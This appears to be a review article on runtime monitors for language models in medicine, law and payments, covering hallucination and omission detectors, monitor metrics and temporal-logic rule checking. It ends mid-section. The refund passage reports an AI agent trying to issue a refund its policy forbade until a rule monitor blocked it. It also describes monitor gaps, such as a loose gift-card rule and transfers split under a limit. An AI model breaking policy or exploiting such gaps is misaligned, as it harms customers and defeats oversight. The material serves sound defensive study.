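# Runtime monitoring and corrective feedback for language models in high-stakes use

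## What a runtime monitor does and which errors it must catch

A runtime monitor is a program or a person that checks what a language model writes while the model is in use. When the monitor finds an error, it may block the text, have it rewritten, warn someone, or alert engineers so they can repair the system. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting one word or word fragment after another, and their false sentences are as fluent as their true ones. Monitors matter most where people act on the text and mistakes can cause serious harm, as in hospitals, law firms, banks and control rooms.

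Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where models draft clinic notes from recorded consultations, summarise charts and write replies to patients. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, searched for peer-reviewed studies of language models in live clinical care up to April 2025 and found only four. These covered data extraction, outpatient reception, group therapy and message drafting. The reviewers list a lack of monitoring after deployment among the problems.

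### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

Developers test a model before they release it, but only on inputs they thought of. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the basic case for monitoring is that safety measures taken before deployment cannot account for every prompt users will write.

Results also depend heavily on the evidence given to the model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared clinical models under several conditions. With no documents to consult, the models answered 73.5% of questions correctly and made high-risk errors in 12.0%. With clean evidence supplied, accuracy rose to 94.1% and high-risk errors fell to 2.6%. Many working systems instead use software that searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. With the standard version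 of this method, accuracy was 76.0%, only 2.5 percentage points higher than with no documents. A hospital that tests a model with clean evidence and then switches on document search has tested a different system from the one its doctors use.

Artsi and colleagues warn that performance may degrade over time as documentation habits, users and patients change. Tests run before those changes don't measure their effects.

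### One wrong dose, from draft to log

In a hypothetical case, a patient leaves hospital on apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The hospital's medication list gives the dose as 2.5 mg twice a day. A language model drafts the discharge summary, which tells the patient's own doctor what happened in hospital, and writes 5 mg twice a day. Both are standard doses, so the draft looks correct to anyone who does not have the chart open.

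The draft is the *output*. The monitor splits it into separate statements and looks for support for each one in the patient's record. For the apixaban sentence, it computes a *signal*, a score or verdict on the output, such as an estimated probability of 0.04 that the record supports the statement. That is below the hospital's threshold of 0.5, so the monitor raises an *alarm*, its decision that the output needs action. In the *correction* that follows, the software might hold back the draft, have the model rewrite the sentence using the medication list, and run the check again, or it might show the sentence and the list entry side by side to a pharmacist.

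The last part is the *record*, which includes the draft, the model version, the signal, the alarm and the pharmacist's decision. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models that assess other models' output, recommends audit logs, version tracking, drift monitoring and periodic re-validation for such checkers. The record also allows a slower kind of correction, in which engineers fix the system itself. If thirty dose errors turn up in a month, nearly all in patients whose dose changed during their stay, an engineer can look for a related fault in the system.

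Each step can fail separately. An old note in the chart may raise the signal by mentioning 5 mg, the dose before admission. The threshold may be too lax. Or the alarm may go off as it should, but a busy pharmacist clicks past it.

### Before release, during generation, after delivery

The apixaban monitor checks the draft before anyone sees it. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a system for chatbots that talk to patients, works the same way. It scores each answer separately for safety risk and hallucination risk, and releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. The check adds a delay, which hardly matters for a summary due tomorrow morning but matters more in a conversation.

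A monitor can also read the text as the model produces it and stop the model partway. This is difficult, according to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, because the monitor has to react fast and has no labels that mark the text so far as safe or unsafe. It must also judge unfinished sentences. For example, "The patient should stop taking" may be sound or dangerous advice, depending on the next word.

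Checking after delivery adds no delay, but someone may act on the text before it is checked. It also tends to cover only a sample. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. They completed an error survey for 356 notes (4.7%) and rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5. Checks are limited to samples largely because of time and expense. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* calls expert review the gold standard for finding factual errors, but prohibitively slow and expensive for routine use.

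### Hallucinations and omissions

A *hallucination* is a statement in the output that neither the source nor the facts support. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports one in which the summary described a patient's moderate aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) as "severe". An *omission* is important information in the source that the output leaves out. Omissions are harder for a monitor to catch because the output contains nothing to flag, so the monitor has to start from the source and check whether the output includes what it should.

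Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted hallucinations and omissions by hand. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations, using 18 combinations of prompt and workflow. On an annotation platform called CREOLA, two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

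The doctors marked 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%) as hallucinated. The omission rate of 3.45% is instead a share of the sentences in the *transcripts* (1,712 of 49,590). Counts per note are easier to compare, at about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more often major (44%, against 16.7% of omissions), but there were so many more omissions that major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84.

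Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, which contradicted what the doctor or patient had said. The negations worried the researchers most because they appeared mainly in the plan, the part of a note where colleagues and patients read what to do next.

Error rates varied widely between configurations, so the 1.47% does not describe any particular system. One of the two best configurations produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. In another, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. It produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the study's total, while a structured prompt without the extra step had produced 9. A plausible improvement can therefore multiply hallucinations sixfold, and a team that changes its prompt after release needs to check again. Human-written notes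 are also an imperfect standard, since an earlier study that Asgari and colleagues cite found an average of one error and four omissions per note.

Omissions were also the most common error physicians reported in a live pilot. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes MedAgentBrief, a tool piloted on a 24-bed hospital unit from August to October 2025, with results published in May 2026. Each morning the unit's 11 physicians received an email with a draft summary for every patient, which they could use or ignore. They gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts and judged one likely to cause moderate harm. That draft reported a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and that the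 tablets were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that this summary posed no risk.

Most of the omissions were milder. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the study as listing unchanged plans for stable chronic conditions, diagnostic uncertainty that the draft only partly conveyed, and details that deserved more emphasis.

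The Stanford figures look better than a raw error rate would, for several reasons. The workflow cross-checked its drafts against the notes and added citations before any physician saw them. Physicians had chosen to use 88 of the 100 drafts with feedback, and they could report only what they noticed. The 2% for hallucinations also excludes inaccuracies, which Stanford counted separately, while the CREOLA doctors marked any sentence that the transcript did not support. Stanford's 2% is also a share of whole summaries, whereas CREOLA's 1.47% is a share of sentences. A CREOLA note had about 29 sentences, so if the errors had fallen evenly, about a third of the notes would have contained at least one.

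Omissions were also the more common error in other hospital studies. In the study with the aortic stenosis case, ten physicians left 147 comments on AI chart summaries, and they complained of missing or confusing information more often than of hallucinations. At a Dutch academic hospital, clinicians compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries without being told which of each pair a physician had written. According to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the AI versions were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted the AI version in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%. A monitor that checks only for false statements would miss much of what these doctors objected to.

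### Unsafe advice, missed emergencies and answers outside the task

*Unsafe advice* is advice that could harm the person who follows it, even if it contains no false statement. For example, the usual dose of ibuprofen is correct in general but could harm someone with failing kidneys. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, 1.8% of answers were unsafe when the models had no documents, and 0.2% when they had clean evidence. The models' confidence was a limited warning sign, averaging 83.8 on the unsafe answers without documents and 94.9 on correct ones.

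In a *missed emergency*, the model fails to react to signs of an emergency in the person's message. For example, someone writes that their chest has felt tight since breakfast and their left arm aches, and the model replies with sound tips on heartburn. Every sentence of the reply may pass a fact check, so a monitor has to read the person's message as well as the reply to catch the error.

An *answer outside the permitted task* may even be correct. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) imagine a tool that reads chest X-rays to help general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. A doctor instead asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The model answers, so the tool now has a use that its maker never declared or assessed. They argue that European medical device law fits language models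 poorly because it starts from a declared intended use. They also hold that providers must keep monitoring for hallucinations once a model is in use.

### How often current models guess

GPT-4, the model in the CREOLA study, is now old, and newer models know far more. They still differ widely in how they respond when they don't know an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, with health and law among its domains. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm where they work, now runs an updated version. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it could have admitted that it did not know.

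Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put it at 50% for both GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The increase between the two Astra models shows that an upgrade can bring more guessing.

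These rates are shares of the questions each model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42%, and it gave a wrong answer to about 5% of all the questions. Models also had to answer from memory in this test, so the rates do not carry over to summaries, where the model has the record to work from.

### Measuring the monitor

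A monitor makes errors of its own, and three fractions describe them:

- **Sensitivity** = faulty outputs that the monitor flags ÷ all faulty outputs. Some papers call it power or recall.
- **False alarm rate** = sound outputs that the monitor flags ÷ all sound outputs.
- **Positive predictive value** = faulty outputs that the monitor flags ÷ all outputs that it flags.

Suppose 20 of 200 discharge summaries contain a wrong dose, and the monitor flags 30 summaries, 16 of which are faulty. Its sensitivity is 16/20, or 80%, and its false alarm rate is 14/180, or about 8%. Its positive predictive value is 16/30, or about 53%, and would drop if errors became rarer, even if the sensitivity and false alarm rate stayed the same. The monitor misses four wrong doses. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* treats such misses as especially important because an unsafe output that raises no alarm may reach a patient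 without any human review. Misses are also the hardest errors to count, because a hospital can calculate the positive predictive value by checking only the flagged summaries but has to review the unflagged ones as well to measure sensitivity.

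## Checking statements against the patient's record

To catch the wrong apixaban dose, a monitor has to compare the draft with the patient's full hospital record, which may include dozens of notes by different people. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this for any text about a patient, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### How VeriFact reaches a verdict

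VeriFact works in four steps:

1. **Split.** A language model rewrites the text as single statements, each making one claim about one subject. In a simpler version, software cuts the text into its ordinary sentences.
2. **Retrieve.** The program has already split the patient's notes in the same way and stored the pieces, which it calls facts, in a database. For each statement it fetches up to 50 facts. The best versions search both by meaning and by shared words, and another model then ranks the hits by relevance.
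3. **Judge.** A language model acting as judge, or *LLM judge*, reads the statement next to the retrieved facts and gives a verdict with a reason.
4. **Add up.** The program reports what share of the statements received each verdict.

There are three possible verdicts. *Supported* means that the notes confirm the whole statement. *Not Supported* means that the notes contradict the statement or confirm only part of it. *Not Addressed* means that the notes do not mention the matter.

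A hypothetical summary reads: "The patient came in with pneumonia and received intravenous ceftriaxone. The patient is going home to a daughter's house on apixaban 5 mg twice a day." VeriFact might handle it as follows.

| Statement | Retrieved from the notes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The patient came in with pneumonia. | Admission note and chest X-ray report, both with pneumonia | Supported |
| The patient received intravenous ceftriaxone. | Nursing notes recording each dose | Supported |
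| The patient is going home to a daughter's house. | Nothing about a daughter | Not Addressed |
| The patient is going home on apixaban. | Pharmacist's note listing apixaban | Supported |
| The apixaban dose is 5 mg twice a day. | Pharmacist's note: dose reduced to 2.5 mg twice a day | Not Supported |

The score sheet would show 60% Supported, 20% Not Supported and 20% Not Addressed. Scoring each claim separately matters here because the second sentence contains a correct drug, a wrong dose and an unconfirmed address, which a single verdict would not distinguish.

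In a real example from Chung and colleagues, VeriFact split an AI-written summary into 30 statements and found 27 supported. One of the other three was that staff put the patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, they had inserted the tube for a procedure. A doctor reading the summary would have had little reason to doubt the stated cause, since the patient did have septic shock.

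The judge's strictness depends on its prompt. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), the prompt defines certainty as part of the claim, so "the patient has pneumonia" contradicts a reference that mentions pneumonia only as a possibility. The prompt also excludes outside medical knowledge, so a plausible claim that the reference does not mention counts as not addressed.

### Agreement with clinicians

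Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. For each patient, they took the doctor's account of the hospital stay from the discharge summary and had Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, write a second account from the notes. VeriFact used the same model to split the accounts into statements and judge them. The accounts yielded 13,290 statements, some whole sentences and some single claims. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the later release, contains 13,070.

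Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement after searching the same notes that VeriFact used. They did not know whether a doctor or a model had written the statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per label. The majority verdict became the reference answer, and other physicians settled the 478 cases where all three chose different verdicts.

According to the January 2025 preprint, VeriFact agreed with the reference answer on up to 92.7% of statements in the AI-written summaries. The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues think this suggests that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician.

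Comparing VeriFact's 92.7% with the clinicians' 88.5% is too generous to VeriFact, for two reasons. First, the 92.7% is for whole sentences, while the 88.5% is for single claims. On single claims VeriFact reached 88.8%, and on whole sentences the clinicians reached 84.7%. Second, VeriFact's figures measure agreement with a consensus, while the clinicians' figures measure agreement with each other, which is harder to achieve. Two people who are each right 94% of the time, and err independently, agree only about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.89). By this rough calculation, which assumes just two possible verdicts, clinicians who agree on 88.5% of single claims are each right about 94% of the time, which is better than VeriFact's 88.8%. On whole sentences the same calculation gives the clinicians about 92%, level with VeriFact. A program that roughly matches one clinician on sentences is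 still useful, given how many hours the labelling took.

### What agreement hides

A judge can agree with clinicians on most statements and still miss most of the unsupported ones, because agreement weights every verdict equally and most statements in a summary are supported. Suppose clinicians find 900 of 1,000 statements supported. A program that marks everything as supported agrees with them 90% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero. A judge that agrees 92.7% of the time makes 73 errors. If all 73 are misses, it catches only 27 of the 100 unsupported statements, but if all 73 are false alarms, it catches all 100. A hospital choosing a monitor therefore needs the sensitivity and the false alarm rate separately.

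The clinicians also disagreed most about the statements a monitor is meant to find. Where at least one of the three chose Not Supported, their agreement fell to between 31% and 34%. When one clinician dissents, only one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33%, so figures this low mean that all three seldom found the same statement unsupported. The reference answer for faulty statements is therefore often a two-to-one vote.

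VeriFact was also poor at distinguishing statements that contradicted the notes from statements that were missing from them. One of its best versions never labeled a sentence from an AI-written summary as Not Addressed, so a doctor could not tell from the label whether the AI had distorted a fact or invented one. When Chung and colleagues merged the two negative verdicts, agreement improved, by 10 to 15% on the doctors' own summaries.

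*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity directly. Its program has GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate each summary sentence against the source five times, and it flags sentences whose average support is low. It flagged 73 of the 83 sentences (88%) that clinicians had marked as hallucinated. But across five collections of medical texts, with the larger GPT-5 supplying the reference labels, the published rates imply that only 22% to 49% of flagged sentences were hallucinations.

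Checks against other sources have the same problem. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks answers claim by claim against treatment guidelines. In its best version, 50.6% of flags pointed to a real hallucination, so counting every flag as a hallucination would have given about twice the true number.

### Errors from searching and splitting

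Retrieval causes some false alarms, because a true statement looks unsupported if the note that confirms it is not among the retrieved facts. The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's performance more than any other setting that Chung and colleagues varied. For sentences from AI-written summaries, retrieving 50 facts instead of 5 raised one version's chance-corrected agreement with the reference from 0.66 to 0.92. Performance was still improving at 50, the most their hardware allowed. Searching the whole record also worked better than searching only the current admission.

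Splitting can introduce errors. One AI-written summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said that they showed no sign of heart or lung disease or of an infection around the eye. VeriFact's splitter turned part of this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no eye infection, but a heart ultrasound cannot show the eye. The judge then has to check a claim that was not in the summary.

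In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) studied the splitting step by itself, having four models split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into single facts. For discharge summaries, OpenAI's o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence, GPT-4o 1.30, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.98 and Meta's small Llama 3 8B 0.60. o1-mini thus produced about 2.6 times as many facts as Llama 3 8B from the same summaries.

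Splitting the same text into a different list of statements can change its score. If a summary contains two false claims, the error rate is 6% when the splitter produces 31 statements and 17% when it produces 12. If the shorter list leaves out both false claims, the error rate is zero and no alarm goes off.

To see whether the lists were accurate and complete, Munnangi and colleagues used two fractions:

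- **Fact precision** = listed facts that follow from the note ÷ all listed facts.
- **Fact recall** = sentences of the note that follow from the list ÷ all sentences of the note.

GPT-4o judged which statements followed from which. Its own lists of facts from discharge summaries were mostly correct but incomplete, with a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 79.0%. Recall rose to 86.9% when sentences were weighted by the number of facts they contain. Medical experts reviewed 20 of the lists and found only one that captured everything in its note. They judged only 45% of Llama 3 8B's facts correct, a more basic problem than missing facts.

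All four models are from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The weakness in the method remains, because the judge cannot check a claim that was lost during splitting. Splitting the text into ordinary sentences avoids this because it keeps every word. But sentences in clinical notes are often fragments, instructions or questions, which are neither true nor false. Chung and colleagues could not assign a truth value to 19.8% of the sentences from doctors' summaries, compared with 0.4% of the single claims that a model extracted from the same texts.

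### Omissions need a search in the other direction

Suppose the pneumonia patient's notes also contain a CT report that describes a small nodule in the right lung and recommends repeating the scan in three months. The two-sentence summary leaves this out. Even if the dose and address were corrected and the summary scored 100% Supported, the patient's own doctor would not know from it to order the scan. VeriFact cannot find this omission because it checks only what the summary contains.

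A monitor that starts from the record to look for omissions will find that the summary leaves out most of the record's sentences, as it should, because a summary that covered everything would be as long as the record. The monitor therefore also needs a measure of which facts are important enough to include. A person or a system has to list those facts, whereas the claims to check for hallucinations are already in the summary.

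Clinicians can list the key facts that a summary should include. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, they did this for each case, and a jury of several language models voted on whether the summary included each fact. The jury agreed with a panel of seven physicians at a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 81%, compared with 67% for a single expert. This works well for testing a system on selected cases, but a hospital would save little work if a clinician had to list the key facts for every discharge.

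Checking against a fixed list of questions takes less work. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) had eleven language models check 50 discharge summaries against 46 standard questions. Judged against a clinician's answers, the models reported nonexistent gaps more often than they missed real ones. A standard list can include "Are any test results pending?", but it cannot cover every fact that matters for a particular patient.

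Bedi and colleagues had a language model rate how important each sentence in the source was and how well the summary covered it. This became unwieldy for long records. In transcripts of consultations, their program picked out 15 of 52 sentences on average for a clinician to review. In the notes behind one hospital's discharge summaries, it picked out 236 of 359, or about two-thirds, which would save a doctor little reading.

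Clinicians do need help finding omissions, though. In a small trial by the same group, three clinicians working without the program found only 50.4% of the omissions labeled by GPT-5. With the program's highlights, 79.0% were either shown on screen or found by the clinician, and the reviews took no longer. But the final summaries may not have been better, since an automated check found that clinicians' edits reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the highlights.

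### Learning from past summaries what matters

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, November 2026) gets its measure of importance from old discharge summaries. Hospitals have many thousands of these, written by clinicians before language models came into wide use, and each one shows which facts from the record its author chose to include. *OmitEHR* uses those choices to build a detector in three steps.

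The hospital first trains a model, which it does only once. Lin and colleagues used 5,000 admissions to one academic hospital, with 2.9 million sentences of notes. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the clinician's account of the stay and labelled it as directly included (5.9%), indirectly related (30.5%) or not related (63.5%). The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict, from a sentence and its place in the record, whether a clinician would have included its content in the account at least indirectly.

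For a new patient, the trained model ranks every sentence in the notes by that probability, which Lin and colleagues call *salience*, and keeps the top 100. An LLM judge then checks each of the 100 against the AI-written summary. OmitEHR reports the ones that the summary does not cover:

**Candidate omissions** = the 100 most salient sentences in the record, minus those that the summary covers at least indirectly.

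In the pneumonia case, the nodule would probably rank high, because clinicians usually relay scan recommendations and the coverage check would find no mention of it in the summary. A line such as "patient slept well" would rank low and would not reach the judge. The judge always reads 100 sentences, so its cost does not grow with the length of the record. Checking one summary took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model rate every sentence. Lin and colleagues suggest that the candidates could also be sent back to the summarising model so that it can revise the summary.

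The evaluation used summaries that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for 25 admissions. It compared OmitEHR with a full LLM pipeline, in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each system without knowing which system each came from.

| Per summary, out of ten candidates | OmitEHR | Full LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
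| Omissions confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed, while the full pipeline did so in 12. The advantage came from lower-ranked candidates, since the two systems did about equally well when Lin and colleagues counted only the top candidate for each summary. The full pipeline also used a small model, and a stronger one might narrow the gap.

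Of the 141 omissions that at least one clinician confirmed, both confirmed only 71, so what belongs in a summary is partly a matter of judgement. The clinicians may also have confirmed omissions too readily, since each candidate came with a short AI-written explanation of its context. Lin and colleagues did not include any false candidates to test whether the clinicians would reject them.

The trial measured how many of OmitEHR's candidates were real omissions, but not how many omissions it missed, which would require clinicians to read whole records of about 580 sentences each. OmitEHR seems to miss a considerable number. It checks only the 100 top-ranked sentences for coverage, and by GPT-5-mini's labels, these contained on average only 52% of the sentences whose content a clinician's summary had reflected. Raising the limit would catch more omissions but would require more checks and give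 the doctor a longer list. A detector trained on past summaries will also give a low rank to anything that clinicians at that hospital have routinely left out.

### When the record is wrong or incomplete

Both kinds of check rely on the record being correct. If someone once entered a penicillin allergy in the wrong patient's record, VeriFact will mark "allergic to penicillin" as Supported, and OmitEHR may flag a summary for correctly leaving it out. Correcting the mistake in a newer note does not remove it from older notes, which the search can still find, and copying and pasting spreads it. If a doctor signs an AI draft containing a false sentence into the chart, that sentence also becomes evidence for the next summary.

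Outdated facts, such as the apixaban patient's old dose, also cause errors when the judge doesn't account for the dates of the notes. Chung and colleagues found that listing the retrieved facts by date rather than by relevance made so little difference that they suspect the judge made little use of information about time.

Other designs handle time and numbers explicitly. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn a claim such as "The patient took blood thinners within the past 12 hours" into a query on the record's database tables, where every dose has a time. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) replaces the LLM judge with fixed tests for negation, numbers and dates. Neither design helps when the record entry is wrong.

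VeriFact also has the opposite problem, because it can't distinguish a true fact that nobody wrote down from an invention. The pneumonia patient may well be going to a daughter's house and have told a nurse so that morning. This problem affected the doctors' own summaries in the MIMIC-III test, since the doctors had spoken to patients and colleagues and had seen notes that the database lacks. Even with the two negative verdicts merged, VeriFact's agreement with the reference answer on single claims from these summaries was only 79.2%. Chung and colleagues expect a similar drop when a doctor edits an AI draft and adds what they know from the bedside. They also warn that VeriFact will flag claims throughout the summary of a patient who is new to the hospital and has almost no notes.

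*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) first sorts the facts in a summary by whether earlier notes support them, then scores the two groups separately. An independent check by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, matched 88.0% of the sorting decisions. The sorting shows which facts lack a source in the notes, but only someone who knows the patient can say whether those facts are true.

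## Checking outputs against written rules: doses, legal citations and payments

A program can check some outputs against written rules without a judge. If a draft orders 50 mg of apixaban twice a day, the program can compare the dose with the permitted range and stop the order. It can also check a new drug against the patient's allergies, a legal citation against a database of court decisions, or a payment against a limit. The same input always produces the same verdict, and anyone can read the rule behind it. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025), a survey of medical agents, recommends that a separate program, not the language model, handle every task that a fixed formula can settle, such as calculating a dose.

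A range check would miss the wrong dose in the apixaban summary, because 2.5 mg and 5 mg are both standard. That takes a more specific rule. For patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, a hospital might write:

The apixaban dose is 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of these criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. For all other patients, it is 5 mg twice a day.

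For an 84-year-old who weighs 55 kg, the program flags 5 mg without searching the notes. But it needs the age, weight and reason for the prescription as separate, current values. If any of these is wrong or missing, it may approve the wrong dose.

### Rules about the order of events

Other rules set the order in which things must happen. Software engineers check these with *runtime verification*, which *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes as a guardrail for language models. An engineer writes the required property in a formal language, and a small program reads events as they occur and reports any violation. Because the program needs only these events, it suits language models, whose internal reasoning nobody can verify in advance.

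Suppose a hospital uses an *agent*, a language model that can operate other software, to send drug orders. One rule is that the agent must not send an order before it has checked the patient's allergies to that drug. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the rule reads:

□ ∀p ∀d ( send(p, d) → ◆ check(p, d) )

Here □ means "at every moment", ∀ means "for every", → means "if … then", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier moment". So at every moment, for every patient p and drug d, if the agent sends an order for d, then it has already checked p's allergies to d. The monitor reads this list of events, or *trace*, one line at a time:

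| Time | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | check(patient 17, amoxicillin) | No violation; the monitor stores the check |
| 09:02 | send(patient 17, amoxicillin) | No violation; the check is in memory |
| 09:05 | send(patient 17, ceftriaxone) | Violation; no check for this drug |
| 09:06 | check(patient 17, ceftriaxone) | No new violation, but the order has already gone out |

To prevent the harm as well as report it, the monitor has to read the 09:05 order before the software carries it out.

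Without the d in the formula, the allergy check for amoxicillin would also count for ceftriaxone. Even with the d, the rule requires only that the check took place, so it would be satisfied by a check that found a severe allergy. The engineer would have to add that the result was negative, and perhaps that the check was less than 24 hours old.

For simple rules, software can turn the formula into a small machine with a few states, such as "not yet checked" and "checked". Sending an order while still in the "not yet checked" state is a violation. *LogicGuard* (2025) uses such machines to check the actions of agents in household simulations and the game Minecraft. But this basic logic cannot count how often something happens. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, it can express "an alarm fires within a set number of steps" but not a limit on the false alarm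 rate over a rolling period. A contractual cap on the share of flagged outputs would also need a richer language.

### Refunds and payments

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies such rules to customer service. Its program, Agent-C, checks each action an agent proposes before the software carries it out. If the action breaks a rule, the agent has to generate another.

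In one test, a simulated shop allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded a PayPal refund. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, tried to issue it even though its instructions stated the policy. When Agent-C was used to compare the request with the payment method on the order, the model refused and passed the case to a person.

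Across shop and airline tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The agents also completed slightly more tasks. The 100% follows from the design, since Agent-C blocks any action that breaks a rule as written. But a written rule may not match the policy. The refund formula in Kamath and colleagues' paper accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", while the policy requires a gift card already in the customer's account. A refund to a stranger's gift card would therefore satisfy the formula and go through unless the refund software checks ownership separately.

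A rule that requires an earlier event also works only if the log records such events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through monitors that required prior approval for risky actions such as payments. In the banking tasks, the monitors flagged 97.4% of the runs in which an attacker had successfully misdirected the agent, but also 79.2% of the ordinary runs. Because the recordings contained no approvals, the monitors treated every payment as unapproved, so the rule only detected payments.

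Simpler payment rules can miss a large sum split into smaller transfers. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of a rule that blocks any transfer above a set amount. The rule checks each transfer separately, so ten transfers of $900 would all pass a limit of $1,000.

### How invented cases reach the courts

The basic rule for legal citations is that a cited case must exist. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of rulings on such material, lists ten fabricated cases in that dispute.

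Fabricated cases get into filings when nobody looks them up. Most of the rulings in the database involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). People without a lawyer usually lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026, *Who Checks the Citations?*). Lawyers have told courts that they were short of time. Opposing lawyers, clerks and judges then have to do the checking, and sometimes nobody catches the fabrication before a decision relies on it. Charlotin records that in April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities.

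Newer models make fewer citation errors, though the decline has not been steady. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default ChatGPT models. The share of citations that were fabricated or had the wrong case name was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for a mid-2024 GPT-4o release, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. Specialised research tools that search real case law also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that put their rates at 17% to 33%.

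Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings by 23 November 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives a total of 712 at the end of 2025. The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, however, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

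Some of the decline may disappear as the database adds cases found late. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, about 230 more than the database held at the end of 2025. The database also leaves out fabrications that no court noticed.

### What a citation lookup catches

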